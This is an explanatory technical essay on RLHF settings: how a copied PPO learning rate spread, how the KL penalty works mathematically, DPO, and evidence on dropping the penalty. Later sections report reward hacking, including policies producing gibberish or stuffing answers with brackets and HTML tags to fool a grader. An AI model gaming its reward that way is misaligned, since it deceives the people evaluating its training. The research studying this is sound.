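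The later study reproduced the pattern that had made the 2020 paper influential. Larger models wrote better summaries after supervised fine-tuning, predicted preferences more accurately as reward models, and beat the human-written summaries more often after PPO. The study's 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Because different people did the work, with different code and pretrained models, it supports the method much more strongly than another paper from the original group would have.

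Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO, and did not search for a better one, so their scaling results did not depend on finely tuned rates. They contrast this with the original work, which they say searched separately for each stage. That somewhat overstates the search for PPO, for which Stiennon and colleagues report "small amounts of experimentation".

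The group changed the models, the code and the learning rate together, so it didn't test the rate on its own. A tuned rate might have produced even better summaries. But if such a simple choice is enough to recover the main findings, the exact values in the older papers probably matter less than a reader would expect from their three significant digits.

### A documented case of copying

Unlike most researchers who use a library's default settings, Brown and colleagues draw attention to doing so. They propose KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), which trains a network to predict how much reward will follow each possible token and derives the policy from those predictions. To compare it with PPO, they modified a copy of the TRL library and "inherited default hyperparameter values from the TRL implementation of PPO".

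Brown's team lists a learning rate of 1.41e-5, four PPO epochs and a discount of 1, all of which match Ziegler's style experiments, but the setup was almost completely different. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the tasks were TL;DR summarization and replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. Each batch held 192 texts, less than a fifth of Ziegler's 1,024. Brown's team kept the same learning rate despite the smaller batch, although Ziegler's team had halved the rate when it halved the batch. Brown's team also downloaded ready-made SFT and reward models, so its own choices mainly concerned the new algorithm.

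Reusing familiar settings is sensible on a small budget. Each run took about five hours on four graphics processors, and the team says it lacked the resources for large searches or many repeats. A familiar setup also lets readers compare the results with other work. But a setting that suits the old method may handicap the new one. Brown and colleagues note that the defaults "had previously been optimised for PPO" and that KLQ might improve with tuning of its own.

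"Optimised" may be too strong a word for the learning rate. Hugging Face's value matches Ziegler's to three digits, so the library more likely copied it than tuned it afresh. If so, the value rested mainly on a choice that nobody had explained in print. Later users could reasonably assume that somebody had tested it, and each new paper that used it made that assumption look safer.

Brown's team then varied the learning rate for both algorithms on both tasks while keeping the rest of the setup fixed, which earlier users of the number apparently had not done. The curves were noisy, but after smoothing, some rates did consistently better than others, and the default was a good choice in all four cases. KLQ seemed, if anything, less sensitive to the rate than PPO.

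This test re-examined the default and supported keeping it, but only for models of one size and runs of 75,000 texts, with success measured by a reward model's score minus the KL penalty. It can't show what happens at larger sizes, where the InstructGPT team saw training break down at lower learning rates. At the scale where academic groups often work, though, copying 1.41e-5 seems to have done little harm. Its history looks like first-degree path dependence, since the number persisted for historical reasons and the available test found no clear disadvantage.

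The learning rate wasn't fixed either. By version 0.23.0 of TRL, the example command on Hugging Face's PPO page used 3e-6, about a fifth of the old value. The 2026 documentation for version 1.9.0, again titled *PPO Trainer*, has the same rate and a single PPO epoch instead of four. The page gives no reason for these values, but the 2024 reproduction is a plausible source, since the page cites it and several of its authors also worked on TRL.

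An example command is weaker evidence than a default in the code, and Hugging Face offers this one only to check that the program runs. The command still uses a dataset labeled "descriptiveness" and "sentiment", the two style tasks from Ziegler's 2019 paper.

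## What the KL penalty does and how its strength was chosen

The strength of the KL penalty changes the goal of training, unlike a learning rate, which affects how quickly and reliably training reaches that goal. All four founding papers on language models subtract this penalty from the reward using almost the same formula, but the penalty's coefficient ranges from 0.001 to 0.1.

### The penalized reward

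KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) the probability of the same answer under the reference policy, the frozen earlier copy of the model. The divergence is an average over the answers that the policy writes:

KL(π, ρ) = average of log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

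The KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. At a divergence of 6 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 400 (e⁶) times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is a sum over tokens, and small changes at each token can add up to a large divergence in a long answer.

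Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward model's score, r, with a penalized reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

On average, the penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward, so β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift. At β = 0.05, offsetting a drift of 20 nats takes one point of reward, and at β = 0.001 it takes 0.02 points.

### From melodies to language models

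The KL penalty comes from KL control, an idea in control theory in which an agent maximizes a reward while staying close to a policy it already has. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to work by Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov in 2005 and 2007.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody and froze a copy of it. They then used reinforcement learning to train another copy to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the frozen one. They did the same for drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. Their objective was the average reward divided by a constant, c, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying it by c gives Ziegler's objective, with c in place of β.

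Earlier researchers had also trained sequence models on data before using reinforcement learning, but they let reinforcement learning overwrite what the model had learned from the data. That is acceptable if the reward covers everything that matters. Rules of music theory don't cover everything that makes a melody pleasant, so Jaques and colleagues used the frozen copy to preserve the rest.

They also compared the full penalty with a simpler one that only adds a bonus for sequences to which the frozen model assigns high probability. Under the simpler rule, the best policy always produces the one sequence with the highest total of reward and bonus. The KL penalty includes a second term, −log π, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many sequences. The average of that term is the policy's entropy, so later papers call the penalty an "entropy bonus".

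Ziegler and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human choices, and gave three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the answers varied, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. The third purpose applied only to the style tasks, where labelers judged style alone and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. This made the penalty part of the task's definition.

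Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two purposes. They did not need the last one because their labelers judged the whole summary. Ouyang and colleagues used the same formula for InstructGPT but gave only one reason for the penalty, to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

Variety also matters less for summaries than for melodies. In their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had every model pick its most probable token at each step, so labelers saw one summary per post from each model, however varied the policy was. Variety could therefore be useful only during training, by helping the policy explore.

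### The best policy under the penalty

For any β above zero, a short formula gives the policy with the highest average penalized reward:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

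The formula appears in Ziegler's paper, and Dymetman gives a compact proof. It starts with the divergence between any policy π and the proposed optimum π*. Substituting the formula for π* gives:

KL(π, π*) = KL(π, ρ) − (average reward) / β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives:

average reward − β KL(π, ρ) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Training maximizes the left side. On the right, β log Z doesn't depend on π, and KL(π, π*) is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. The left side is therefore highest when π equals π*.

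Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.9999 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 1.98, gives the probabilities in the table. The average reward rises from 0.4 to 1.02, and the divergence is 0.34 nats, so the reward minus the penalty is 0.68. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30 (the logarithm of 10), for a net of −0.30, which is worse than the unchanged reference policy's 0.4.

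At the optimum, all three answers have the same penalized reward, 0.68, and the policy can't gain by moving probability from one to another. With the simpler bonus that Jaques's team tested, the totals would be −0.36 for A, −0.61 for B and −0.30 for C, so the best policy would always answer C.

At β = 0.1, the exponents are ten times as large, so C gets nearly all the probability, and with no penalty it would get all of it.

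Training may stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this using a known reward, the output of a classifier trained to recognize positive Amazon reviews. They estimated the best policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each one by exp(r/β). After 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs, the PPO policy's reward was still clearly lower than that of the best policy with the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. A team that copies β but not the length of training may therefore end up with a different policy.

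Another obstacle, according to Dymetman, is that the network may be unable to represent the best policy. In a toy example with 27 possible three-token sequences, the nine correct ones are those whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't directly compare the first and last. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent of its probability on one correct sequence, although other policies with the same restriction would have come closer to the ideal distribution. A weak penalty can therefore fail to preserve variety even when the formula gives a varied best policy. Large language models are much less restricted, and Dymetman presents mode collapse (the loss of nearly all variety) as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee.

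### The objective as Bayesian inference

Three years after Ziegler's paper, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the method was very popular but the motivation for the penalty was still not widely understood. They proposed reading the formula for the best policy as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior, or updated belief.

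In the three-answer example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 7. At β = 1, C's higher reward multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, so the posterior odds are just above even. At β = 0.1, the same difference in reward multiplies them by about 485 million. Beta therefore sets how much weight a given difference in reward has relative to what the model learned earlier.

On this reading, reinforcement learning with the penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a manageable family of distributions for the closest match. This follows from the rearranged equation above, where maximizing the left side means minimizing the divergence from π*.

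Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models on human preferences. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They report comparable results from generative distributional control, which minimizes a different divergence that doesn't correspond to any reinforcement learning problem. They conclude that matching a target distribution explains the standard method's success better than maximizing reward does.

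One objection to preserving a full distribution of outputs is that someone who asks for a summary or a translation wants only the best one. One reply is that the distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. This reply is reasonable, but it justifies variety as a means to better answers without establishing how much variety a summarizer needs.

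The Bayesian reading gives the penalty's form a firm justification that the early papers had not spelled out. It doesn't justify a particular strength, and Korbak and colleagues admit that it offers "limited guidance" on choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in Anthropic's 2022 experiments.

### Seven settings that are hard to compare

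The founding papers set the penalty's strength as follows:

| Paper | Task | Strength | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Descriptive continuations | β adjusted to reach 6 nats | Mean 0, variance 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful continuations | β adjusted to reach 10 nats | Mean 0, variance 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | News summaries | β = 0.1 | Mean 0, variance 1 |
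| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | β = 0.03 | Mean 0, variance 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | β = 0.05 | Shifted so that human-written summaries average 0 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Customers' prompts | β = 0.02 | Shifted so that labelers' example answers average 0 |
| Bai and colleagues | Conversation | β = 0.001 | The reward model's raw score |

The fixed values of β aren't enough to show that the penalty was steadily loosened, because its strength also depends on the scale of the rewards. The best policy depends on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it cancels in Z, so the shifts in the 2020 and InstructGPT papers don't change the reward scale.

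In Ziegler's paper, one unit of reward is one standard deviation of the scores that the reward model gives to the reference model's texts. In the later papers, a one-unit gap between two texts corresponds to a 73 percent win rate for the higher-scoring one. Converting between the two scales requires knowing the standard deviation of the later papers' scores. If it were 2 in the 2020 paper, that paper's β of 0.05 would equal 0.025 on Ziegler's scale, a slightly weaker penalty than Ziegler's 0.03 for the same task. If it were 1, β would still be 0.05 on Ziegler's scale, and the 2020 penalty would be stronger.

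Answer length also affects how strong the penalty is, because the reward model scores each answer once but the penalty adds up over its tokens. Ziegler's style continuations were 24 tokens long, while InstructGPT's answers could reach about 1,000. A drift of 0.25 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over 24 tokens and 250 nats over 1,000. At β = 0.02, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.12 and 5 points, respectively.

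Even with the same reward scale and length, the effect of β depends on the reference model. Dymetman takes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and asks which β makes the best policy correct 90 percent of the time. The answer is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 percent of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90 percent of the time, β has to be infinite, because the policy shouldn't move. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate and calculating β from it.

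Ziegler and colleagues had done something similar for their style tasks by choosing the divergence and letting β follow. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. The team's adaptive controller corrects β step by step:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

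If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, the error is 0.5. The limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. If the policy is at 5.4 nats, β falls by 1 percent. Because no step changes β by more than 2 percent, doubling it takes at least 35 steps.

A target in nats means the same thing whatever the scale of the reward, so it is safer to copy than a fixed β, but how strict it is still depends on the length of the text. A target of six nats allows an average of 0.25 nats per token in a 24-token continuation, but only 0.012 in a 500-token answer. TRL turned adaptive control on by default, so its users didn't have to adjust β to the scale of their reward, but they still had to find a target that suited their own texts.

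The teams say little about how they chose the fixed values. Ziegler and colleagues state 0.1 and 0.03 without explaining the difference, and Stiennon and colleagues simply report 0.05 for their two main runs. Ouyang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They compared several strengths using human ratings and found the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02.

Each later team kept the formula for penalizing drift from a frozen model but chose a new coefficient. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, say that they compute the penalty "in the same way as" the 2020 paper, though they use a different β. With the learning rate, by contrast, an exact number passed from a paper into a library.

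### DPO builds the penalty into the loss

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the pairwise loss for reward models depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

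loss = −log σ( β log [ π(preferred) / ρ(preferred) ] − β log [ π(rejected) / ρ(rejected) ] )

The policy now replaces the reward model. Its implied reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original probability. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the best policy's log ratios for C and B are 1.32 and 0.32, and the gap of 1 equals the gap between the two answers' rewards.

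When training starts, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training still pushes the policy strongly to move further. At β = 0.5, it falls to 0.41. A smaller β therefore permits more drift, as it does in the original method. To reach a predicted preference of 73 percent at β = 0.1, the policy must change the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of about 22,000.

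With PPO, a researcher can switch the penalty off by setting β to 0. In DPO, that would fix the loss at log 2 for every pair, and the policy would learn nothing. Anyone who wants to do without the reference policy has to design a different loss. DPO added to the path dependence by making the penalty harder to drop, because its derivation assumes the penalty, which was optional in PPO.

The derivation also assumes one fixed β and one fixed reference policy. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that this can worsen results, and they describe several attempts to relax the assumption. For example, TR-DPO periodically updates the reference policy during training, and β-DPO adjusts β for each batch of comparisons.

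The ε-DPO method adjusts β for each preference pair. It estimates how the policy would behave at a slightly higher and a slightly lower β by combining the outputs of the current and reference policies, which DPO already computes. If either change would separate the preferred answer from the rejected one more clearly, the method makes that change for the pair.

Methods that adjust β differ in which pairs get the higher value. β-DPO gives it to pairs that the policy already separates by a wide margin, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, ε-DPO tended to do the opposite and raise β for pairs that the policy had difficulty telling apart. Both methods improved on ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chatbot benchmark. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the starting point, and after a correction for length, DPO won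 40.3 percent of comparisons, β-DPO 43.4 percent and ε-DPO 46.4 percent. The DPO and β-DPO figures come from earlier papers, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap. The results suggest that a single fixed β isn't the best choice, but they don't show how β should vary.

Other methods, including SimPO, ORPO and CPO, remove the reference policy from the loss. They replace the implied reward with other measures, such as the odds of each answer under the policy alone, so comparing them with DPO shows the combined effect of the new measure and the missing penalty.

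## Whether the KL penalty is needed

Every founding paper on language models used the KL penalty, but it has drawbacks. The training code has to keep a frozen copy of the model in memory and run it on every answer, and the penalty makes the policy less likely to learn high-reward answers that were improbable under that copy. Teams that have trained without the penalty disagree about whether it is worthwhile, in large part because their rewards came from different sources.

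### Early results with the penalty switched off

Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a policy they trained without the KL penalty, using their sentiment classifier's score as the reward and excerpts from novels as prompts. After an excerpt about a woman's love for a man, the untuned model continued in ordinary prose. The tuned policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and it wrote the same words after two unrelated excerpts. Its average score corresponded to a 99.97 percent probability of positive sentiment.

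The team also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which still rewards variety but doesn't pull the policy toward the reference policy. The resulting policy varied its output a little more but still wrote gibberish, including "Love this ride instantly". The penalty therefore kept the answers readable by keeping them close to natural text rather than by encouraging variety.

This test is striking, but it covers a narrow case. The classifier was trained only to sort product reviews, so it hadn't learned to give gibberish a low score, and the team deliberately relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. A reward model trained on people's judgments of whole answers should give at least some nonsense a low score even without the penalty.

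Ouyang and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use. They compared values of β, and people gave the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. Values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results. A β of 0 did badly even though these runs also mixed in ordinary pretraining data, which is another way to restrain drift. This is the best evidence for the penalty in the founding papers. However, a standard InstructGPT run had a fixed length of 256,000 answers, so the policy without a penalty may have done badly only because it trained for too long.

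Anthropic's 2022 team wrote that its KL penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". With β at 0.001 and a divergence that usually stayed below 100 nats, the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. On that reward scale, a gap of 0.1 moves the predicted preference between two answers from 50 to 52.5 percent. The team's conclusion rests on this arithmetic rather than on a comparison of runs. It also may not apply to teams with a fixed reward model, because Anthropic regularly retrained its reward models, which reduces the same errors that the penalty is meant to limit.

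### A penalty that works like early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimization, the problem that the KL penalty is supposed to solve. Over-optimization means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality improves. Measuring it requires knowing the real quality at many points in many runs, and asking people each time would cost too much. The team, all at OpenAI, instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies to maximize a smaller model's score while tracking the gold score.

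At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the policy has drifted about 20 nats. It falls to 0.79 at 100 nats and returns to its starting level of 0 at 148 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies trained against them could drift further and reach a higher peak.

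The team then varied the penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and the penalty only made them settle at an earlier point on it. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping, which means ending a run before it gets worse. At a given divergence, the penalized runs scored higher on the smaller reward model but no higher on the gold model, so the smaller model's score became more misleading. The team set the penalty to 0 in all its other experiments.

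This result need not contradict the InstructGPT ratings, although both used the same kinds of prompts and models. If the penalty only stops the drift, a run of fixed length without it will go past the peak and get poor ratings, while a run with a well-chosen β will settle near the peak. Ending the unpenalized run at the peak would work equally well, but in practice nobody can see the gold score, so finding the right moment takes human ratings. Finding the right β also takes human ratings, but once a team has found it, the exact length of the run matters less.

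Gao and colleagues warn that their finding "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's clipping band also slows the policy's drift, and they could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. Another limitation is that the gold standard is itself a reward model. If it shares a weakness with the smaller models, such as scoring long answers too highly, a policy can exploit that weakness without lowering the gold score.

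### Rare answers with enormous scores

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much can go wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behavior substantially while adding very little KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

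They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on how often the error is extreme. In a light-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks at least exponentially as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed one, such as wealth, it shrinks more slowly, and a single extreme case can dominate the total.

Suppose that, for answers from the reference policy, the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². It then overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000 points. If a new policy gives such answers 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by roughly 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference policy. A policy could get the same gain from errors above a million points, which occur once in a trillion answers under the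 reference policy. It would need to give such an answer only once in 100,000 times, and the divergence would be 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, so their quality would not have improved. With rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

Light tails prevent this. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), a gain of 10 points requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, whether it comes from errors above 1,000 or above a million. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They concede that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

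To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On text from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would diverge by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. The tests therefore did not find the dangerous heavy tails in these models, though they measured the scores and not the errors in them.

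The theorem shows that harmful policies with low divergence can exist, but not whether training would find them. This is a reason not to rely on the penalty alone, but it doesn't suggest that removing the penalty would help. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward, which can't exceed some maximum, rules out the problem.

### When a program can check the answer

In training for mathematical reasoning, a program often compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 or −1 otherwise. This removes one of the main reasons for the KL penalty, because there is no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

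In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong describe an open recipe of this kind, which uses GRPO without its usual KL penalty. They write that preference training aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far, whereas a model that learns long reasoning can diverge greatly from its starting point, so the restriction is "not necessary".

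That argument is incomplete because large drift shows only that a penalty would have an effect, not that the effect would be bad. Dymetman shows that the always-correct policy closest to the reference policy is the reference policy with its wrong answers filtered out. If the reference policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, the filtered version is only 2.3 nats away, and at 1 percent it is 4.6 nats away, so being correct doesn't by itself require a huge divergence. But a real network can't just filter its answers, and learning a new way to reason may take it much further from the reference policy.

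The *DAPO* experiments don't settle the question either. The team's first GRPO run scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, and the finished recipe scored 50 percent. The team added its changes one at a time and reported the score after each, but removing the penalty is not one of the reported steps.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with PPO. The team trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems, rewarding only correct answers. Training stayed stable without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, and rewards also rose steadily in versions with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The largest model beat a DeepSeek model built on the same base, with a tenth of the training steps. This is good evidence that reasoning training can work without the penalty.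 The comparison with DeepSeek doesn't show how much worse the results would have been with the penalty, because the two projects also used different algorithms.

Both recipes start from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so a KL penalty would have kept the policy close to a model that had never learned to answer questions in the desired way. That is less useful than staying close to a carefully trained SFT model.

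*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also dropped the penalty for this kind of training, while Moonshot's Kimi team kept it for stability.

Omitting the penalty has also become a custom. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long answers, leaves it out "following DAPO". When the reward comes from human preferences, the custom is still to include it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new way to penalize harmful answers but adds the usual KL term to its objective, "as done for fine-tuning".

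One argument for keeping the penalty, even when the checker makes no mistakes, is that it can preserve variety in the model's solutions. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by three methods, with probabilities of 6, 3 and 1 percent. Without a penalty, a policy that always uses one method gets the same reward as a policy that uses all three. With a very small penalty, the best policy keeps the original proportions, using the methods 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. Dymetman cites several studies in which models trained on checkable answers became more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems over many attempts, sometimes fewer than the base model. These results fit the theory but don't test the penalty, and a weak penalty may not preserve variety in a real network.

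Dymetman adds that training with no reference policy risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new training doesn't exercise. InstructGPT directly tested whether the penalty prevents this, with disappointing results.

### Other ways to restrain a model

After preference training, InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the 175-billion-parameter model's score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 when the prompt included worked examples. On French-to-English translation, it fell from 39.9 to 26.6.

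Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty on their smallest model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. Even at a β of 2, 100 times their usual value, scores on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply.

Mixing in pretraining data worked better. For each group of answers, the code calculated the usual PPO update and a next-token update on GPT-3's pretraining text, multiplied the second by 27.8, and applied both together. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote. The largest model's scores returned to 69.9 on SQuAD and 36.8 on translation, with little change in labelers' preferences. But when the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on both reading tests slipped slightly below GPT-3's.

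The two methods probably differ because they act on different text. The code calculates the KL penalty only on the policy's answers to the training prompts, so the penalty doesn't directly restrain the policy on other inputs. Pretraining data covers a much wider range of text. A team that builds on someone else's model may not have that data. Supervised examples are an obvious substitute, but they usually cover a narrower range, so OpenAI's results don't show that they would protect the same abilities.

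Model averaging restrains the parameters instead of the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues kept a running average of the policy's parameters, giving each new version a weight of 0.8 percent. If they updated the average after every training step, it lagged about 124 steps behind the latest policy in a run of roughly 4,000. This smooths out sudden changes but keeps the model close only to its recent versions, so it can't prevent a slow drift away from the SFT model. Averaging the finished policy with the SFT model would pull it back toward the start. The paper lists the running average without explaining it, so how much it contributed to the results is unclear.

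Ackermann and colleagues tested two further alternatives. One is the reference reset, which periodically replaces the frozen reference policy with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then limits drift within each period but not over the whole run. In theory, this is the same as using a weaker penalty. With a fixed reference policy ρ, the best policy is proportional to ρ exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the best policy in the next round is proportional to ρ exp(r/β) × exp(r/β), or ρ exp(2r/β). Two full rounds at β therefore give the same policy as one round at β/2.

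The experiments came out differently. The team trained models on TL;DR summaries and judged their output with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written summaries 62 percent of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78 percent with resets. No fixed penalty that the team tried matched the resets. Two of the other three models also improved, by about 8 and 16 points, while the fourth, which already won 82 percent of the time, did not. Resets did not consistently beat a fixed penalty in the team's later experiments on general instructions, and they made little difference to DPO.

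The team's explanation is that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. They argue that answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes tend to sit on narrow peaks, where a small change sharply lowers the score. Between resets, the reward leveled off first, then the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers.

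Their other alternative, gradient regularization, favors flat regions directly. It replaces the KL penalty with one proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which is large where the reward changes steeply. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the code compares the gradient at the current parameters with the gradient after a small step along it. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions rather than tokens, and the team notes that the method could fail if the reward model gave high scores to a broad region of wrong answers.

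### Which rewards need the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues also compared training small Qwen2.5 models with no restraint, with a KL penalty and with gradient regularization, under three kinds of reward. They tuned the strength of each restraint. For general instructions, the reward came from a model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model that also judged the final answers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the reward came either from rules that checked the answer and its format or from a language model that graded the solution from 1 to 5.

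| Source of the reward | Model size | Before | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language model as grader | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as grader | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
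| Rules | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The reward-model rows give the percentage of wins against a reference answer, and the other rows give the percentage of problems solved.

With a reward model, the penalty helped at every size. This is evidence against the idea that it only replaces early stopping, because the team stopped all these runs early based on their win rates. The difference from Gao's result may be due to the algorithm. Ackermann's team made only one update per batch, so PPO's clipping never took effect, while Gao's runs had that restraint even with the penalty at 0. The restrained methods also had more than one chance to do well, because the team searched for the best strength of the restraint.

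The largest effect came with a language model as the grader. Without any restraint, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved only 1.9 percent of the problems after training, far fewer than before. In the runs with the smaller policy, the team found that answers filled up with extra brackets and HTML tags that fooled the grader. The grader was given the correct answer, but that is not enough if the policy can still influence the score in other ways.

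When rules determined the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. But rules can still reward the wrong thing. Without regularization, the smaller model optimized too heavily for the points given for correct formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy without regularization kept rising on the easiest questions after step 250 but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent on the hardest group. Gradient regularization reduced both problems, so some restraint can be useful here even if keeping the model close to its starting point is the wrong kind.

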